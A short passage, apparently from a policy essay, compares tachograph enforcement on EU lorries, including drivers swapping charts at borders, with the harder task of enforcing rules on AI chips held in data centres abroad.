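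Tachographs offer the closest comparison, since the owner is a business with a commercial reason to break a safety rule. Inspectors rely on other records, and a firm can lose its licence if caught. The comparison weakens when a state owns the chips or protects the company that does. Even within the EU, enforcement depended on which country a lorry was in. Under the paper system, an Italian driver who normally left out his chart would put one in to cross the Alps, while a German driver going the other way took his out. To fix this, the EU lets German police prosecute an Italian driver who can't show satisfactory records for the previous week in Italy. That works because the lorry has to enter Germany, but a data centre can serve customers abroad without its chips leaving the country.
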